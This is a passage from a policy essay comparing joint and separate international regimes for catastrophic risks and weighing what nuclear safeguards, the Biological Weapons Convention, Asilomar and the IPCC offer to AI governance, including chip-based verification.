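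A test of sorts came in 2026, when war in the Gulf disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and cut supplies of oil, food and fertiliser. On 24 August, Guterres announced that the UN had formed a task force. According to 央视新闻's *联合国成立工作组应对霍尔木兹海峡危机* (2026), a Chinese state television report, the UN planned to register, check and monitor ships and help to defuse incidents, beginning with cargoes of fertiliser and its raw materials. By mid-October the United States and Iran had still not agreed. *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) quoted an official overseeing the scheme, who warned that parts of Asia and Africa could run short of food unless the two countries agreed within weeks. In AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*, a senior official said shortages could push 45 million people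 into severe food insecurity.

This was close to the kind of shock Guterres had described in 2023, and he responded without an Emergency Platform. A platform might have brought in lenders and fertiliser producers sooner. But the plan lacked the consent of two governments at war, and a platform could not have secured it.

### The American law of 2022

The United States went further, at least in law. In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored it.

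The Act covers both global catastrophic risk and existential risk in the strict sense. Its examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies. The Act does not name AI, but the last category easily covers it. So all four of the letter's risks fall under one American statute, passed more than a year before the letter.

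Congress gave most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and it combined joint assessment with joint response. They had to:

1. report to Congress on the risks within a year and every ten years after that, including expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years;
2. add to the federal emergency plans a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe, with food, water, shelter, medical care and communications;
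3. test that strategy in a national exercise within a year of drafting it;
4. recommend to Congress what further preparations and legal powers the government needs.

Unlike Guterres's platform, the strategy is a plan for delivering relief. It requires officials to plan for the same basic needs whatever has broken the supply chains, whether a pandemic or a nuclear exchange, and to encourage households and towns to manage for a time without federal help.

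Only the first of these duties has produced a clear public result. RAND's assessment of six hazards appeared in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It only partly did what Congress asked, because RAND reviewed the hazards separately and did not combine them into one estimate. The next report is not due until 2033, a very long gap given how quickly AI is changing.

It is much harder to establish whether officials have met the Act's other duties. Governments often keep emergency plans confidential, so the lack of a well-known public strategy does not prove that FEMA failed to write one. There has also been no prominent national exercise of the kind the Act describes. Meanwhile, policy has moved away from the Act's approach. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review that would give state and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. He also wanted critical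 infrastructure policy to move from an "all-hazards" approach, meaning common plans for any disaster, to a "risk-informed" one that concentrates on selected dangers. The Act remained law, but an administration that wants a smaller federal role in disasters has little reason to complete its largest disaster plan quickly.

### Britain and *Future Proof*

British officials regularly compare risks such as floods and terrorism in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a shorter version, the National Risk Register. In June 2021, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*. Toby Ord, who estimated the risks in *The Precipice*, wrote it with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. *Future Proof* said the existing system neglected extreme risks, meaning the rare ones with the worst consequences.

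Their main proposal was a government chief risk officer with a supporting office. Banks have long had such officers, who check the risk-taking of other departments without sharing their incentives. The proposals also called for officials to look further ahead, for outsiders to challenge officials' assumptions, and for a national institute for extreme risks. Besides these general measures, there were proposals for particular dangers. One body would take charge of preparing for biological threats, and companies would screen all orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. The government would hire more technical experts on AI and commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command systems.

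The government adopted some of the proposals for managing the risks together, but in weaker forms. It extended the classified assessment's time horizon for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. Its Resilience Framework of December 2022 created a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. That official has some of a chief risk officer's duties but lacks the independence that was the reason for having one. The government did not set up the proposed institute.

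The British government did rather more on the specific risks. The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 gave one minister the lead on biological threats, and voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA followed in October 2024. The Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, but that promise does not rule out AI in the command system. In late 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, whose technical staff test leading models. *Future Proof* had recommended much less than such an institute.

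The think tank's influence is uncertain. Ministers had just been through COVID-19, and a House of Lords committee also recommended a chief risk officer. The release of ChatGPT probably did more than any report to prompt the creation of the AI institute. The case is still informative because one team argued for both shared machinery and specialist measures in the same document, and the government found it easier to create a new body for one risk than to appoint an independent official to oversee all of them.

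### Proposals from outside government

The most ambitious proposals have come from people without the power to carry them out. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on catastrophic risk, launched its New Shape Prize to find better ways for states to manage such risks together. It received more than 2,700 entries, and in 2018 three winners shared $1.8 million. One winning team proposed rewriting the UN Charter to give global institutions much stronger powers. Of the efforts covered in this section, this plan comes closest to a single regime. Changing the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and no government has taken up the plan.

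The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* is more modest. It collects experts' accounts of dangers such as climate change, weapons of mass destruction and AI in military decisions, and discusses how to govern each. The foundation also paid for Hoffman's brief and helped to fund the Stimson Center's 2026 report. Much of the detailed commentary on the Emergency Platform therefore comes from a circle that favours stronger global institutions, which makes its optimism less credible but its account of the objections more credible.

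### The letter's four requests, on four separate tracks

In their letter, the Elders asked for progress in four negotiations. States have kept these negotiations separate, so their record can be roughly compared with that of the joint schemes.

At the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024, rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. Developing countries had wanted $1.3 trillion a year, which the agreement includes only as a wider aspiration. The United States, the world's largest economy, has since left the Paris Agreement, so it is not helping to meet the target.

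Nuclear arms control has gone backwards. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped deployed warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. Ponzio and colleagues record that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome. It was the third in a row to fail.

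The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Governments left the hardest question to an annex, which will set out how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what vaccines and medicines they receive in return. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The United States has left both the negotiations and the WHO.

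The Elders' letter asked only for a start on AI governance, and states have made one by appointing a UN scientific panel and beginning a global dialogue, though neither can bind a government or a company. In September 2026, Guterres called runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality "three existential threats" and gave almost half of a press conference to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He also warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if only a few countries observed them. His three threats did not include nuclear weapons or pandemics, which are both in The Elders' letter.

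These negotiations don't isolate the effect of governing the risks together. Supporters of separate regimes can cite the pandemic talks, which produced a treaty text while the Emergency Platform was reduced to a request to consider the idea. But the nuclear talks were also separate, and they collapsed. Rivalry between the United States, Russia and China, and the US retreat from international bodies, hampered all of these negotiations. No state has ever operated the platform, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

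The number of governments that must agree explains more of the pattern. The World Health Assembly could adopt its agreement without the United States, and Congress could order an assessment without any other government's consent. A limit on American and Russian warheads needs the consent of both countries, and the fertiliser plan for Hormuz needed the consent of the United States and Iran. Combining the four risks in one negotiation would not remove any of these vetoes, and it could let a government that objects to the terms on one risk hold up agreement on the other three.

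## What nuclear, biological and climate regimes can offer AI

Even if the vetoes disappeared and governments put all four risks under one treaty, they would still need people to check compliance. Specialists who defend separate regimes start from this problem. They argue that a rule has to fit what it governs, and that nuclear rules are enforceable because of facts about uranium that aren't true of viruses, carbon dioxide or software.

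### What an inspector could count

An inspector at a nuclear plant can weigh the material needed for a bomb. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make and give off radiation. If the plant began the year with 500 kg of this material, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg, the inspector should find 520 kg.

Weighing material tells an inspector very little at a biology laboratory. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so the staff could destroy a stock before the inspector arrived and regrow it from one hidden vial. Tanks that could produce a weapon are also used to make vaccines. The inspector would learn more from reading the safety records and asking the staff what the work was for.

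Climate verification is mostly paperwork. Governments estimate most of their emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel burned by a standard factor. Burning a tonne of hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 10 million tonnes reports about 24 million tonnes of emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, foreign experts review these national inventories, but no government has to let them into a power station. A 1% error in an inventory hardly matters to the climate, whereas 1% of a large plutonium store could be enough for a bomb.

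An AI model is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. They could instead count the advanced chips in a data centre, because training a leading model takes many thousands of them.

AI resembles a pathogen because it can be copied, but the chips it needs resemble uranium. Much of the argument about a nuclear model for AI depends on which of these matters more.

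### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The agency says it applied them in 190 states in 2024 and reached conclusions about 175. The basic unit of safeguards is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

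| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to turn it into metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
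| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The conversion times help determine how often inspectors visit. States declare their material and the design of their plants. Inspectors compare the accounting records with their own measurements, fit seals and cameras, and take samples from the surroundings. They look for sudden large thefts and small ones that add up over a year. The glossary also lists tricks they must expect, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection. A data-centre operator could borrow chips in the same way.

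The system took decades to become this thorough. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the early version focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system, although some failures may remain undiscovered.

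The IAEA system is much weaker in the states that have nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's conclusions about China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States cover only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. That list includes the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, which an AI agency would have to inspect most closely.

### The proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

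Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, and Guterres soon backed a similar idea. The proposals vary, but *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes them as generally involving an agency that sets safety standards, monitors compliance and spreads the benefits of AI. Some would have the agency track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium.

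Afina and Lewis (2023) argued against this in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a London think tank. They said that bombs require special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software that people can copy and use almost anywhere. They also said there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Given the later findings on AI and virology, this second claim now looks weaker than the first.

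AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no clear threshold for a treaty to stop states from crossing, because its military and economic value grows by degrees. Nuclear weapons do have one, since even a state's first crude weapon changes how its enemies behave. The article also describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. It argues that chips don't qualify because smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

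These are good objections, but they prove less than the critics suggest. Uranium enrichment is also a matter of degree, yet the IAEA draws a line at 20%. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where peaceful use ended. Governments had to negotiate that boundary because the technology did not determine it.

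The reply to the scarcity objection is that chips, though imperfect, are still unusually easy to control. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks their supply is much easier to monitor than nuclear supply. He points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines TSMC depends on. He expects that an agency could track the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the top hundred.

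Inspectors would need to do more than count chips, because the same chips can train a weather model or a model that designs weapons. Baker therefore suggests building mechanisms into the chips that would let an inspector check that a training run follows the rules without seeing the company's data. Engineers would first have to make these mechanisms secure and affordable, but he estimates that inspections would then cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. He advises starting with a limited system, as the nuclear powers did when they inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

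An AI equivalent of the significant quantity is harder to define. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as today. But if a treaty set its limit at 100,000 chips and better algorithms halved the number needed every year, after three years a developer could do the same work with 12,500 chips, without reaching the treaty's limit. An AI agency would need the power to revise its threshold often, which states seldom grant. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls would do little about a dangerous model that had already leaked.

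### Borrowing methods instead of the agency

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools, which avoids the argument about whether AI is like a bomb. Krawec worked out three in detail. She rated a shared database of public information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own version gathers news, papers and other public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Voluntary reporting by companies came next, since they already publish "system cards" about the abilities and risks of new models.

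She rated a compulsory, confidential inventory of data-centre hardware as the least feasible of the three, because it requires a central body with the power to demand it. That inventory is also the closest to what Baker needs. AI governance could soon copy the parts of the nuclear system that catch honest mistakes and public boasts, but the parts that would catch a determined cheat still depend on a treaty.

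Fujimoto and Benz (2026) also point out, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, that no instrument can yet show, to every expert's satisfaction, that a model is safe. By contrast, American inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that many uses of the comparison don't require the technologies to be alike, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a fair reason to study the IAEA, but a much weaker reason to copy it.

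### What Iran shows about enforcement

Iran is the hardest current test of the nuclear regime. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

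EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most enriched uranium, dated 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025).

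By November 2026, inspectors had been shut out of Iran's bombed nuclear sites for 17 months. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Attackers had also hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

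The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish one. Wasil traces how an IAEA report on Iran led to UN sanctions, then to negotiations and a deal with intrusive inspections, which lost much of its force after the United States withdrew in 2018. He finds the same weakness in the chemical weapons regime, whose agency found Syria in violation, but Russia shielded Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In both cases, inspectors gave governments good information, and powerful governments then acted in their own interests.

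The Iran nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or less, though nobody knows yet. If he is right, governments would have to agree in advance how to respond to a violation, because the Security Council would not have time to debate it.

### A ban without inspectors

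The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents according to their purpose. States may keep dangerous microbes for vaccines or protective research, but not in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A ban based on purpose suits dual-use technology, and it would suit AI better than a ban on models above a certain size. It is also very hard to check, because an inspector who finds a fermenter cannot see what the state intends to use it for.

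The negotiators left out verification partly for that reason. The Soviet Union also opposed intrusive inspections, and Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections because they thought germ weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the 1990s states began to negotiate a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would probably also object that inspections would expose their secrets.

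Experts still disagree about how much harm the omission has done. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. Sceptics point to the Soviet programme. A shared taboo may be enough to restrain most governments, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating on a larger scale than any other country.

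States reopened the question in 2022 by setting up a working group on seven topics, including verification. By late August 2026 it had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5% of its draft report. The rest includes some of the oldest disputes, such as whether importing countries can challenge refusals to sell them biological technology or exporters have the final say. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the United States also questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted progress on a scientific advisory mechanism but doubted whether it was enough to finish on time.

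The group has begun its last scheduled session, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, set for 7–11 December 2026. On the first day, Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even a full agreement, which would go to a review conference in 2027, would mainly create advisory bodies and another group to discuss verification.

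### Asilomar and the review of risky research

Biologists have also tried to regulate themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, with more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab for riskier work, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

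The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and the public had almost no part in the decisions. Admirers say the scientists stopped voluntarily and won public trust. Critics reply that they defined the problem as laboratory safety, which they were qualified to solve, and left the political questions for later. An AI meeting that discussed only technical safety would neglect the political questions in the same way.

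Berg doubted that others could easily repeat the success. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, he said that scientists in public institutions must act early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field. Company researchers already dominate AI. The 1976 guidelines bound only federally funded work, which made up most of the field at the time.

Modern oversight of dual-use research also relies on control of funding. The American rules date from 2012, after two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The original policy listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven worrying effects, such as making a disease more contagious or helping it to evade vaccines. Researchers had to report any project that involved at least one of each. A university committee weighed the benefits against the danger and agreed safeguards with the funding agency, which could refuse to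 pay. The government widened the policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

AI companies do a version of the first step when they test new models for dangerous abilities before release. They have no outside funder who can refuse a project, so a government would need a different lever, such as a licence or a condition on its own purchases. The disputes among biologists would also carry over to AI. Some virologists say broad rules delay vaccine research, while critics doubt that a university can fairly judge a project that brings in grants. The conflict of interest is much larger when a company reviews its own flagship model.

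### How climate scientists report to governments

Afina and Lewis thought an international AI agency should take inspiration from the IPCC, which has informed governments about climate change since 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. It produces an assessment in four steps:

1. Governments approve an outline and, with observer organisations, nominate experts, from whom the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose the authors.
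2. The authors assess the published research and attach standard terms to their findings. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%.
3. Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who received more than 78,000 comments.
4. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to reject wording that contradicts the science.

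The last step is the most controversial. In 2014, delegates removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the material stayed in the longer report. Its defenders accept some dilution because governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved.

AI now has two bodies of roughly this kind, and neither uses line-by-line approval.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
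|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | AI summit in Britain, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists for each assessment | About 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Timing | Full assessment every five to seven years | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates between | Yearly; preliminary report in July 2026 |
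| Role of governments | Approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint members, who serve independently |

The UN's AI panel has somewhat weakened the objection that AI moves too fast for a body like the IPCC. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February, over American objections. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Biological weapons negotiators have spent four years on a comparable advisory body without creating one, largely because they need consensus, while the Assembly can vote. The panel's speed limited the depth of its preliminary report, though. According to the United Nations, the report had to cover seven broad domains, and Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* puts its length at 59 pages.

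Secrecy is a more serious problem. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but much of the best evidence about a new AI model is inside the company that built it, and neither AI body can demand it. Both rely mostly on published research and on what companies choose to release, so their reports may describe last year's public models well but miss what a laboratory is testing now. The IAEA is a better example here than the IPCC, because states give it confidential declarations. A scientific panel with a similar right to see company data, and a duty to protect it, would be useful, but governments would have to write that right into law.

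Governments can recognise a risk without doing enough to reduce it. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed the climate convention two years later, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The first report of the UN's AI panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology, according to IISD. Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026), and Ressa asked in an interview whether member states would act (UN News, 2026). Governments discussed the findings in Geneva in July 2026, at the first session of the non-binding Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

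The treaty that protects the ozone layer offers a way to narrow this gap. Its members must review their limits at least every four years, using reports from their own expert panels, and they can tighten existing limits for everyone without new ratification. Their task was easier because a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes soon became available. An AI agreement could still copy the timetable and the procedure, which would let its members lower a chip threshold as algorithms improved.
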